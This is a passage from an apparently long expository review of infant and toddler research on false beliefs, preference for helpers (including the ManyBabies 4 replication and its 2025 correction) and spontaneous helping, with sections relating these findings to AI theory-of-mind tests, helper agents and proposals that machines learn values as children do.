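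The ignorance condition may partly explain the negative result, because the bear's back stayed visible through the doorway and toddlers may not have realised that it could not see. The team designed this condition to match later tests of false beliefs rather than to be as simple as possible, and warned in advance that a negative result would not show that toddlers lack the ability. They also suggest an explanation more generous to the toddlers, who may have expected the mouse to help the lost bear by giving away its own hiding place.

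But a confusing ignorance condition cannot explain why toddlers did poorly when the bear knew where the mouse was. They looked at the correct exit about 62% of the time in the last practice trial and 56% in the knowledge condition. The knowledge condition may also have been too complicated, because the bear leaves and returns and the mouse changes boxes. Adults looked back and forth between the two animals during the move, whereas toddlers mostly watched the mouse. If toddlers didn't notice that the bear was watching, the test could not measure how they interpreted it.

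The project therefore weakens any claim that toddlers readily track what others know whenever they watch someone act, but it does not rule out that they have this ability. The better evidence for it comes from experiments in which toddlers help a real person.

### The case for early understanding

Psychologists who think that infants understand false beliefs point to the variety of tests infants have passed. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) answered Perner and Ruffman with experiments meant to show that 18-month-olds understand false beliefs about what an object is as well as where it is. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, infants seemed to change their expectations once someone told the actor where the object was. A fixed rule that people look for things where they last saw them would not predict this change.

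In *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) reports that toddlers judge characters by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location keeps the action from turning out well.

Psychologists who think infants understand false beliefs say three-year-olds fail the spoken test because of its other demands. The child has to produce an answer and hold back the wrong one, and children with better working memory and self-control do better. This explanation is plausible, but it does not explain why infants often fail the tests that were meant to remove those demands.

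A wide range of positive results makes it less likely that a flaw in one method explains them all, but it does not reduce the risk of publication bias. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy (2018) reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind and found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones. Infants may understand false beliefs, but nobody has yet found a test that shows it reliably across laboratories. The evidence that four-year-olds understand them is far stronger.

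### False beliefs in AI research

Tests of language models mostly use written versions of the spoken false-belief test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave models 40 sets of stories. A model passed a set only if it answered correctly on all eight versions, most of which involved no false belief. GPT-4 passed 75% of the sets, about as well as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to stories like these, such as making the containers transparent, could make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly. Both studies used models now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

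This work relies on the false-belief test, but not on the claim that infants understand false beliefs. When Sally is wrong about where her marble is, the answer based on her belief differs from the answer based on reality, whether a child or a model is being tested. The comparison with six-year-olds depends on spoken tests, whose results are solid. It is less clear that a pass means the same thing for a model as for a child. A child who passes one false-belief test usually passes others that look quite different, so psychologists can learn a lot from a single story. Researchers have to check whether that is also true of a model, and Ullman's altered stories are one way to do it.

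In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the behaviour of simple simulated agents. In their version of the Sally-Anne test, they moved an agent's target while the agent couldn't see it. They knew what each agent could see, so they could check the network's predictions without any data from children.

*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (2020) relies more on the infant findings. To check its model, it adapts the 2007 window experiment and a later variation in which 18-month-olds first tried on a blindfold that was either opaque or secretly see-through. When the actor put on a blindfold that looked the same, only infants who had worn an opaque one expected her to act on a false belief. Matching the 2007 result is poor evidence that a machine works as a toddler's mind does, because toddlers do not reliably produce that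 result. A machine that passes these tests has still predicted an action from a false belief, which may be useful.

Whether infants understand false beliefs matters most to anyone who argues that, because babies have this understanding, it should be part of the "start-up software" that Lake and colleagues proposed. That argument would need much better evidence from infants. If children acquire the understanding only at around four, they have had years of conversation in which to learn it, and a machine might learn it from language too.

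An AI assistant still needs to understand false beliefs, however children develop that ability. If a user asks for directions to a meeting that a colleague has just moved, the assistant should realise that the user doesn't know about the change and mention the new location.

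## Do infants prefer those who help?

In 2007, psychologists reported that babies of six and ten months notice when someone helps or hinders another, and that they prefer the helper. Many readers took this as a sign that part of human morality is inborn. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, babies chose the helper about half the time, as they would by chance. Other studies still find the preference, including one of five-day-olds, so psychologists disagree about whether it exists and, if it does, how to produce it in an experiment.

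### The climber on the hill

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reported the original experiment. Babies watched a wooden circle with large plastic eyes, the climber, try twice to get up the steep part of a hill and slide back both times. On the third try, either a helper came from below and bumped the climber to the top, where it bounced up and down, or a hinderer came from above and bumped it to the bottom. The helper and hinderer were a square and a triangle, and the researchers varied which shape played which role.

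The babies watched the two events in turn until they lost interest. An experimenter then held out both characters and noted which one the baby reached for. All 12 of the six-month-olds chose the helper, and so did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If the babies had been choosing at random, at least 26 of the 28 would choose the helper in about one of every 660,000 experiments.

To test whether babies simply like things that push upwards, the researchers replaced the climber with a red block that had no eyes and never moved on its own. One character pushed the block up the hill and the other pushed it down, but the block had no goal to help or hinder. Babies chose the two characters equally often. In other versions, babies preferred the helper to a neutral character that did not interact with the climber, and preferred the neutral character to the hinderer.

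### Did babies just like the bouncing?

The control left another difference between the two events. The climber bounced at the top after being helped but not after being hindered. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012) proposed that babies enjoy the bouncing and dislike the collision between the two characters. On this account, babies choose the helper because it appears in the same scene as the bouncing, and they don't need to understand helping.

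Scarf and colleagues first removed the climber's bouncing and offered ten-month-olds a choice between the helper and a neutral character. Seven of eight chose the neutral character, which had not collided with the climber. The team then varied when the climber bounced, with 16 babies in each condition. Twelve chose the helper when the climber bounced only at the top, 12 chose the hinderer when it bounced only at the bottom, and the babies split evenly when it bounced in both places.

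Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the new puppet show had made the climber's goal unclear, and that babies who could not tell it wanted to reach the top had no reason to see either character as helpful. In their own show, the climber's pupils were glued so that it always looked uphill. In the new one the pupils were loose, and gravity made the climber look downhill much of the time. The climber also moved at the same speed in both directions, so it did not seem to struggle up and fall back, and it sometimes moved on its own between bumps.

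*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) tested this explanation on babies aged 6 to 11 months. Some watched the films each team released with its paper, and others watched new films that separated the climber's gaze from the bouncing.

| Experiment | Climber's eyes | When the climber bounced | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After help | 12 of 16 |
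| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, films from 2007 | Fixed uphill | After help | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf's films | Loose | After help | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, new films | Fixed uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new films | Loose | After help | 12 of 25 |

The last two rows are the best evidence against the bouncing account. Babies preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill and never bounced, but showed no preference when it bounced without looking uphill. The collisions cannot explain these results either, because both characters collided with the climber.

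Scarf's most striking result was that babies chose a hinderer whose victim bounced, but the table has no result for that arrangement with the climber's eyes fixed uphill, because Hamlin did not test it. If babies still chose the helper there, that would be strong evidence against the bouncing account. The two teams also got different results from what should have been the same display, 12 of 16 in one laboratory and 9 of 24 in the other. This may be because Scarf's babies watched the display on a stage and Hamlin's watched it on film. With groups this small, some of the difference may also be chance.

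### Failed replications, then ManyBabies 4

By then other laboratories had begun trying to repeat the work. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* describes two attempts to replicate a related experiment, in which a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. A different group of experimenters ran each attempt, and the first group followed the published method as closely as possible. Neither attempt is regarded as a success.

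Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. They showed animated films to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and half (16) chose the helper.

The fourth ManyBabies project was meant to settle the question, and Hamlin, whose finding it tested, was one of its leaders. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. The team preregistered the study and gave every laboratory the same films. Some infants saw the climber helped and hindered (the social condition), while others saw characters push an inanimate object up and down (the nonsocial condition).

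In the social condition, 49.34% of babies chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. The difference between them was in the opposite direction to the one the original finding predicts, which is a stronger preference in the social condition. Babies showed no preference at any age in the range.

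The percentages correspond to 149 of 302 babies choosing the helper and 148 of 265 choosing the upward pusher. A simple 95% confidence interval for the social condition runs from about 44% to 55%. The project's data are consistent with a slight preference for helpers but rule out a rate near the original 93%, at least for these films.

The loss of 44% of the babies is high but not extraordinary for this kind of experiment. In Hamlin's 2015 study, 38% of the babies in the first experiment and 32% in the second dropped out or were excluded, mostly for fussiness, mistakes in the procedure or failure to choose.

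### The 2025 correction

The project's researchers later corrected a sentence about whether babies who had habituated chose differently from babies who had not. A baby has habituated when its interest in the events has clearly dropped before the choice, which is a sign that it has taken them in. The paper originally said that habituated babies were more likely to choose the helper or upward pusher (53.29% against 49.21%), and a defender of the 2007 finding could have used this to argue that the effect appears in babies who pay enough attention.

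*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers had misread their statistical model. They had coded the social condition as 1 and the nonsocial condition as 0. With that coding, the model's coefficient for habituation describes only the condition coded 0, so the effect they had taken to be general was an effect among babies who had watched an inanimate object. Coding the conditions as 0.5 and −0.5 gives the average effect across both, which was small and not reliable (a coefficient of 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.63).

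The coefficient was 0.70 in the nonsocial condition and averaged 0.20 across the two conditions, so it must have been about −0.30 in the social condition. Babies who had taken in the helping and hindering were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the helper. The correction leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged and removes a possible reason to discount the null result.

### How the result compares with earlier studies

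*Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis prompted partly by the failed replication, pools 181 effect sizes from published and unpublished studies of 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months. The infants could reach for, or look at, characters who helped, comforted or acted fairly, or characters who did the opposite. On average, 64% preferred the kinder character (95% confidence interval 61% to 68%).

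If the true rate in ManyBabies 4 had also been 64%, we would expect about 193 of the 302 babies to choose the helper, with a standard deviation of about 8. Only 149 did, which is more than five standard deviations lower. The next table gives the probability of a result at least that low for several possible true rates.

| True rate of choosing the helper | Babies expected out of 302 | Chance of 149 or fewer |
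|---|---|---|
| 64% (average in the meta-analysis) | 193 | 1 in 7 million |
| 61% (lower end of its interval) | 184 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 58% | 175 | 1 in 700 |
| 55% | 166 | 1 in 36 |

These figures treat each baby's choice as independent, which slightly overstates the certainty if babies tested in the same laboratory tend to behave alike. But the probability at 64% is so small that this hardly matters. Chance cannot explain the difference between the two results. Either the average in the meta-analysis is too high, or it describes a mixture of experiments that the ManyBabies films don't belong to.

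Both have some support. The meta-analysis found no evidence of publication bias, but studies with larger samples reported smaller effects, which is a common sign of it. Each effect also comes from only about 22 infants on average. If the meta-analysis overstates the preference threefold, like the average meta-analysis in the comparison mentioned earlier, the true preference is about 5 points above chance instead of 14, or roughly 55%, which is just inside the ManyBabies interval.

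The 58% in the table comes from *Prosocial evaluation* (Tan, 2024), an informal meta-analysis by a Stanford graduate student. It covers only tasks in which infants reach for, help or reward one of two characters, so it is a better comparison for the hill experiment than an average that includes looking tasks. Scenes of helping and hindering produced smaller effects than scenes of giving and taking. Studies from Hamlin's laboratory tended to report larger effects than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tan calculated that a study would need 224 infants to detect the average effect reliably, far more than any study in the analysis had tested. ManyBabies 4 tested more than that in its social condition.

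### Five-day-old babies

The most surprising recent evidence comes from *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025). Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested babies averaging five days old at a maternity hospital in Catania. Newborns can't reach for a puppet, so each baby sat on a parent's lap while two short animations looped side by side for a minute at a time. A camera recorded which one the baby looked at.

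In the first experiment, a grey ball approached another ball in one animation and moved away from it in the other. In the second, a ball tried to climb a simplified hill, and another ball then pushed it up or down. In the control condition of each experiment, one ball was inert, so the other ball was approaching, avoiding or pushing an object. The third experiment was a preregistered repeat of the hill scenes.

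| Scenes | Average looking at approach or helping | Average looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Same, with an inert ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Same, with an inert ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

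Newborns can hardly have learned about helping from watching people. They looked much longer at the helping scenes in both the original experiment and the replication, and the replication's result is more credible because it was preregistered. However, the replication did not include the inert-ball condition. The researchers had planned to add it, but the first author moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

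The inert ball is also an incomplete control. In the helping scene, the second ball pushes in the direction the first was already trying to go, and in the hindering scene it pushes the opposite way. Newborns may just like to look at two things that move in the same direction. An inert ball cannot test this because it has no movement of its own for the other ball to match or oppose. Geraci and colleagues accept that their babies may have responded to this alignment rather than to anything moral.

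The second experiment also has some odd details. The preference for helping appeared in the first of the two trials (27.5 seconds against 12.8) but not in the second (18.1 against 17.2). With the inert ball, babies looked significantly longer at the downward push in the first trial. That scene contains no hindering, so the difference must have come from some visual feature of the animations or from chance. Either possibility is a reason for caution with groups of 18.

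The article introduces its experiments by listing positive findings from infants aged three months and older. It does not discuss the failed replications, although the journal accepted it more than six months after the ManyBabies 4 results came out.

### Why the results disagree

In the original experiment, 26 of 28 babies chose the helper, which is too many to explain by chance alone. Something about the experiment must have influenced them, though it need not have been the helping. Even if 64% of babies really prefer helpers, as the meta-analysis estimates, 26 or more out of 28 would choose the helper in only about one in 2,000 experiments. When Hamlin later used the 2007 films, 20 of 24 babies chose the helper, which suggests that the unusually strong result came from something in the show or in how the laboratory ran the test.

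Poor films are a popular explanation for the failure of ManyBabies 4. Michael Frank, in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*, mentions the suggestion that they were too fast. The study also shares the general problem of relying on one set of materials. Both meta-analyses found that the size of the effect depends on whether infants watch a live show or a film, and in Tan's analysis of choice tasks, live shows gave the larger effects. But film as such cannot be the problem, because in Hamlin's 2015 study, 39 of the 49 babies who saw films of a climber looking uphill chose the helper.

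The hill may also be a poor choice of scene. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published after the ManyBabies result, used a scene with a ball and found that infants looked more at helpers. The paper lists five failed replications, including ManyBabies 4, and notes that most replication work has used the hill or the box, where the effect may be smaller. It also suggests that looking is a more sensitive measure than reaching.

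That second suggestion would help explain how newborns could show a preference that six-month-olds do not, but the meta-analyses give it little support. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* found a similar preference whether it was measured by looking or reaching. Tan found a larger effect for looking, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

ManyBabies 4 also left open the possibility that the preference develops after 10.5 months, but the infants Schlingloff and colleagues tested were over a year old and split evenly, and the newborn study suggests that it develops earlier. Neither meta-analysis found that the preference grows with age. A small effect fits the evidence as a whole better than a late-developing one. Perhaps 55% of babies choose the helper in a typical hill experiment, with more doing so in some other scenes. Most of the published experiments tested far too few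 babies to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

In the *Moral kombat* episode of the podcast It's Innate (2026), Hamlin discussed the conflict between the newborn study and ManyBabies 4. The episode also covers Hamlin's recent trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. If that pattern holds up, the cause may be something about laboratory visits rather than babies' ideas about helping. Testing the same babies with the same films in both settings would be a good way to find out.

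### Is it about morality?

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom made a limited claim about morality in their 2007 paper. They argued that a baby with no stake in the events is still "rendering a judgement about the value of a social act", as quoted by the science journalist Goldman in Scientific American. They saw this impartiality as one component of moral judgement and suggested that the ability to evaluate others in this way might be universal and unlearned. Hamlin later argued for an "innate moral core", in which some parts of morality develop without any experience of right and wrong.

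Although Spelke is a nativist, she does not think these findings have any moral content. In her theory of core knowledge, one system represents agents pursuing goals, such as reaching for a toy, and another represents social beings engaging with each other. Recognizing help requires both, because a helper has a goal that concerns someone else's goal. Spelke thinks infants cannot combine the two systems until about ten months, when they begin to learn language.

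Younger infants would then need another reason to prefer the helper, and Spelke suggests imitation. The helper goes up with the climber, whereas the hinderer comes down. Infants may see the helper just as the character that does what the climber does, which is a sign that the two are socially engaged. Spelke and Lindsey Powell reported in 2018 that infants prefer characters who imitate others.

Hamlin answers with experiments that separate helping from imitation. In the 2015 study, the upward pusher matched the climber's movements whether or not the climber looked uphill, but babies preferred the pusher only when the climber's gaze made its goal clear. In 2007, babies preferred the helper to a neutral character that went up the hill in the same way without touching the climber. In 2023, Brandon Woo and Spelke herself found that eight-month-olds preferred a character who served another's goal,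 even when that character imitated less than the other one did. Hamlin also cites evidence that babies of this age consider intentions, preferring a character who tries and fails to help over one who tries and fails to hinder.

These are good answers to the imitation account if the results are reliable. But most of them come from experiments in which small groups of babies chose between two characters, the same kind of evidence that ManyBabies 4 failed to reproduce. Psychologists need to establish that the preference exists before they can learn much from its details. A preference for helpers also wouldn't amount to morality, because holding a ladder for a burglar is a form of help. To show that babies care about more than whether someone gets what they want, an experiment would need to include some goals that are better than others.

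### Computer models of helping

Cognitive scientists turned scenes like the hill into mathematics soon after the original study. Tomer Ullman and colleagues published *Help or Hinder* in 2009, at a leading machine-learning conference. They extended the idea of inferring goals from actions, described earlier for single agents, to agents whose goals concern each other. In simplified form, the utility of a possible helper is

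U = ρ × R − C

where R is how well the other agent does by its own standards, C is the cost of acting, and ρ (rho) is how much the possible helper cares. A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one. An observer who sees the action can work backwards to ρ, but only with some idea of what the other agent wants.

An observer sees one character push another up a hill and thinks helpers and hinderers are equally common. If the observer is 90% sure that the climber wants to reach the top, and the only alternative is that it wants to reach the bottom, the chance that the pusher is a helper is also 90%. If the observer has no idea which way the climber wants to go, the chance is 50%, and the observer learns nothing from the push about the pusher's intentions. Hamlin's 2015 results fit this pattern, since babies preferred the upward pusher only when the climber looked uphill. If babies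 merely liked bouncing or upward movement, we would not expect this result.

Ullman and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of adults, so later difficulties in replicating the infant findings do not affect their results. Those difficulties matter more for a 2013 paper in which Hamlin, Ullman and others used a model of this kind to explain the choices of ten-month-olds. In their experiment, one character let a second character reach one of two toys. Infants favoured the first character if it gave access to the toy that the second preferred, provided that the first had been able to see which toy that was. The model explains these choices well, but the experiment needs a larger replication.

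PHASE, a set of computer-generated animations released in 2021, tests whether machines can recognise when simple shapes are helping or obstructing each other. Like the 2009 model, it relies on human judgements of the scenes rather than infants' choices. A machine can also recognise hindering without disapproving of it.

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a learner could acquire moral values. The learner starts with a way of representing how much weight a person gives to the welfare of others, infers those weights from what people do and say, and moves its own weights towards those of people it cares about. It therefore has to care about someone at the start, or it would have nobody to learn from. A reliable preference for helpers at six months would make that starting point more plausible as an account of children. But the model does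 not specify an age, and the early concern it needs could be a baby's attachment to her caregivers, which does not depend on judging how strangers treat each other.

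## Do toddlers help without being asked?

If an adult drops a pen and strains to reach it, many 18-month-olds will pick it up and hand it over, even if nobody asks, thanks or rewards them. Laboratories in several countries have found this, so the evidence is much stronger than the evidence that infants prefer helpful characters. Psychologists still disagree about why toddlers help. Some think they have an unlearned wish to help, while others think helping develops from encouragement at home and an interest in what other people are doing. AI researchers have cited the behaviour too, but few of their methods depend on it.

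### Ten problems for an adult

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken and Tomasello gave 24 children aged 18 months the chance to help a man they had just met. He ran into ten problems of four kinds. Each problem had a control version in which much the same thing happened but he did not need help.

| Kind of problem | Example | Control version |
|---|---|---|
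| Object out of reach | He drops a marker by accident and cannot reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Physical obstacle | He bumps into closed cabinet doors while trying to put magazines inside | He bumps into the doors while lifting magazines onto the top |
| Wrong result | A book slips off the stack he is building | He puts the book beside the stack |
| Wrong means | He drops a spoon through a hole in a box and gropes for it, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon in on purpose |

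Each child saw five of the problems and the control versions of the other five, so for each task, 12 children saw the problem and 12 saw the control. For the first 10 seconds, the man looked only at the object. He then looked back and forth between the object and the child, and after 20 seconds he mentioned the problem ("My marker!"). He never praised or rewarded a child for helping.

In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, children performed the helpful action significantly more often than in the control version. They gave 84% of their help in the first 10 seconds, before the man had looked at them. A simple liking for fetching things is unlikely to explain this, because in the control version they did not reliably fetch what he had thrown away.

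The study's best-known figure is that 22 of the 24 children helped at least once, but each child had at least five chances. Children with only a 40% chance of helping in each of five tasks would produce about the same figure. The four unsuccessful tasks may have been harder to understand. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* suggests that a child may need to work out how to help as well as what the adult wants.

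Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young chimpanzees raised by humans. Each had up to 13 chances to hand an object to a familiar caretaker. They did so 5, 10 and 9 times when she was reaching for it, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the control version. They did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues tested whether 36 infants and 36 chimpanzees would help people they did not know. In the infants' version, someone snatched a woman's pen and put it out of her reach. Of the 18 infants who saw her reach for it, 16 handed it over at least once in ten trials. Twelve of 18 chimpanzees did the same with a stick. Offering a reward did not make either species help more.

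In a second experiment, the infants who had helped had to get past obstacles to reach the pen. They kept helping, but now about as often when the woman was not reaching for it as when she was. The researchers think the infants remembered that she wanted the pen. But the infants may equally have learned a fetching game, so this experiment is weaker evidence that infants will go to some trouble to help.

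### Cheap help and costly help

The basic finding has held up well. The review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help in tasks like these, though how often they help varies between cultures. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, 53% of one group of 18-month-olds handed back a dropped pen. That is lower than 22 of 24, but these children had only one chance to help. If every child had a 53% chance of helping in each task, about 98% would help at least once in five tasks.

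Toddlers take longer to start helping in ways that require more of them. According to *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, children begin to share food and toys at around 18 to 24 months, but at first only when someone makes it clear that they want some. From about two years, they begin to share without a prompt and to comfort people in distress.

*Why help others?* describes an experiment, published by Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell in 2010, in which toddlers of 18 and 30 months could lend a treasured hair clip to an adult who needed it, or their own blanket to an adult who was cold. Some did, but the researchers found that giving up something of their own was the hardest kind of help at both ages. The evidence that toddlers help is therefore strongest for small practical favours.

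### Why toddlers might help

Warneken and Tomasello argue in *The roots of human altruism* (2008) that infants are "naturally altruistic" and that social experience shapes this tendency later. They point out that toddlers help without reward, probably before they care about their reputation, and that chimpanzees help too. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) adds that toddlers help even when nobody is watching or thanking them, and sometimes before the adult has noticed the problem. They are therefore unlikely to be helping mainly for praise.

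Toddlers also seem to enjoy giving. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues, 2026) found that toddlers showed more happiness after giving than after receiving. This supports the idea that they help from an inner motive, but they could have learned to enjoy giving by seeing how much it pleases other people.

Many mothers expect their children to help before 18 months, which weakens the 2006 paper's claim that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) asked mothers of 16-month-olds whether they expected their child to help. About 89% said yes in rural Uganda, 98% in urban Uganda and 54% in the UK.

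Vreden and colleagues followed 273 infants at these three sites. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother asked her child to put three objects in a box, and the researchers rated how insistent she was from 0 to 3. At 16 and 22 months, the infants watched an experimenter drop cups, a bottle and its lid, and reach for them. Infants with more insistent mothers helped the experimenter more, and their odds of helping were about 1.5 times as high for each extra point on the scale. Pleading and explaining, the usual style in the UK, made no detectable difference to helping there.

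Mothers in both rural and urban Uganda were more insistent than British mothers, but only the rural infants helped the experimenter more than British infants did. Insistence alone therefore cannot explain the differences between the sites. The link between mothers' insistence and infants' helping could also reflect the infants' effect on their mothers, since a mother may insist more if she knows her child is likely to help.

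Experiments disagree on whether encouragement causes toddlers to help. Dahl and colleagues reported in 2017 that explicit encouragement increased simple helping in younger infants. Warneken and Tomasello reported in 2013 that parents' presence and encouragement made no difference to young children's helping. Both findings could be right if encouragement matters most when children are just beginning to help.

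Toddlers may also help because they like joining in. In 1982, Harriet Rheingold reported that children of 18 to 30 months readily took part in an adult's chores. But a toddler who has just put laundry in a box may soon take it out again. Warneken and Tomasello noted in 2006 that earlier studies of chores had no control conditions, so the children might have enjoyed the activity without caring whether the adult needed help.

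The 2006 controls deal with much of this problem, but perhaps not all. A child who puts a fallen book back on a stack may want to help the man or may just want to finish the stack. Vreden and colleagues did not count it as helping when an infant put a dropped cup on the experimenter's tower, because they could not tell these motives apart. Younger toddlers also depend heavily on what they can see. At 14 months, they can hand over an object that someone is looking at and reaching for, but unlike 24-month-olds, they do not use the person's earlier actions to work out which of two hidden objects she wants.

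*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes an interactionist view, in which both children's own motives and their social experience matter. This view fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Toddlers can help without being asked or rewarded, but nobody has tested toddlers with no experience of helping, and the experiments cannot easily separate concern for a person from interest in what the person is doing.

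### Do rewards put children off?

Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008) tested in another way whether toddlers help because they want to. Older children who expect a prize for drawing may draw less once the prizes stop, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. If toddlers already want to help, rewards might likewise make them want to help less.

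The 36 children helped an adult pick up dropped objects five times. Each time, she gave a third of them a cube to use with a musical toy ("For this, you get a cube"), praised another third, and did not respond to the rest. All the children then had nine more chances to help, with no reward or praise, and had to leave an attractive toy to help. Children who had received cubes helped 53% of the time, compared with 81% after praise and 89% after no response.

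The gap between the cube group and the group that got no response is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. With 12 children in each group, a gap smaller than about 0.85 would not have been significant, so the published figure may well be an overestimate. The experiment also left out children who had not helped five times, so it provides little evidence about reluctant helpers. Only two children stopped helping altogether, both in the cube group.

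No direct replication with children this young appears to have been published. The closest support is a conceptual replication with older children and a different behaviour. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (Ulber and colleagues, 2016) found that children shared less after material rewards than after praise or no reward. It also found that the drop was not explained by children getting even with a partner who had stopped rewarding them.

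In a student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata Ramírez (2024) adapted the 2008 experiment for 51 four-year-olds in Medellín and reported that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This hardly contradicts the original study, in which most rewarded children also kept helping, only less often.

Rewards can also increase helping while they are being offered. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites a study in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. The 2008 finding about what happens when rewards stop is promising but unconfirmed, and it does not show that rewards always discourage helping.

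### Machines that help

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for AI helpers in simulated homes. A program called Bob watches a character called Alice do a chore once. Bob must work out her goal, such as having two plates and a wine glass on the table, and then help her achieve it in a different apartment. The score depends on whether they finish in time and how much faster Alice is with help.

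One part of the program inferred the goal after training on 1,011 tasks with the correct answers supplied. About 96% of the items it listed as part of the goal were correct, and it found about 96% of the items that belonged there. Another part chose Bob's actions, and planning ahead worked best. When the researchers gave Bob a random goal instead, Bob often undid Alice's work, and their goals conflicted in 40% of the trials.

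The paper cites the 2006 toddler study in the first sentence of its introduction, as evidence that humans show altruistic behaviour early. It then says that children "robustly" recognise goals without much prior experience, and contrasts them with AI systems. This overstates the 2006 result, because the toddlers helped reliably in only six of ten tasks and the study did not measure their experience. A talk on the benchmark also opened with the study, but the benchmark's tasks, training and scores do not depend on it. Bob, the AI agent, does not have to decide whether to help, because the researchers made that choice in advance.

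Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built helpers that do not infer a goal at all. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Here, the helper's reward was a measure of how many options another agent had. The simplest version of the measure uses entropy:

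H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move the other agent might make next. If it is equally likely to make any of four moves, H is 2. If only one move is possible, H is 0.

In one test, the other agent could reach an apple only if the helper held a door open by standing on a switch. The helper learned to do this when it counted the other agent's options far enough ahead. In another test, the apple was in a dead end. A helper that did not look far enough ahead blocked the way in, because the other agent would have few options there.

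Franzmeyer and colleagues cite no toddler studies. Their helper is a program that maximises a person's options, so it might keep handing back a marker that the man threw on the floor on purpose, whereas a toddler usually leaves it there. The 2008 finding about cubes is not an argument against training such a program with rewards, because the reward is a number used to adjust the program during training, and the finished program can go on helping without it.

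Other AI work uses evidence about helping more directly, but not the toddler experiments. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to people playing an online cooking game, in which passing onions to another player took time they could have used to score points. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on children with mathematical models to ask whether machines could learn to cooperate with children. But they studied help that earns a good reputation, and Warneken and Tomasello think reputation matters little to toddlers.

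*Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) borrows the developmental-psychology idea of paternalistic helping, in which the helper acts on its own judgement of what someone needs. The paper uses this idea to model why a person can learn more from having something pointed out than from seeing it alone.

The controls in the 2006 study may be more useful to engineers than its main result. Engineers could test a household robot on the same pairs of situations, such as a dropped marker and a discarded one. The robot would pass only if it helped with the dropped marker and left the discarded one alone.

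## Arguments that machines should learn values as children do

Most children grow into adults who usually keep their promises, help their friends and feel bad about hurting people. Some AI researchers think engineers should copy how this happens, but they disagree about what to copy. Proposals include the order in which children learn, the kind of experience they have, the way they internalize their parents' approval, and the drives they are born with.

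Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular history of the field, described experiments on newborn imitation, overimitation and toddlers' helping alongside research on machines that imitate people or infer their goals. De Kai's *Raising AI* makes the case for general readers. According to a review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, it argues that people should think of AI as something they are raising rather than something to defend against.

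### Teaching values from the start

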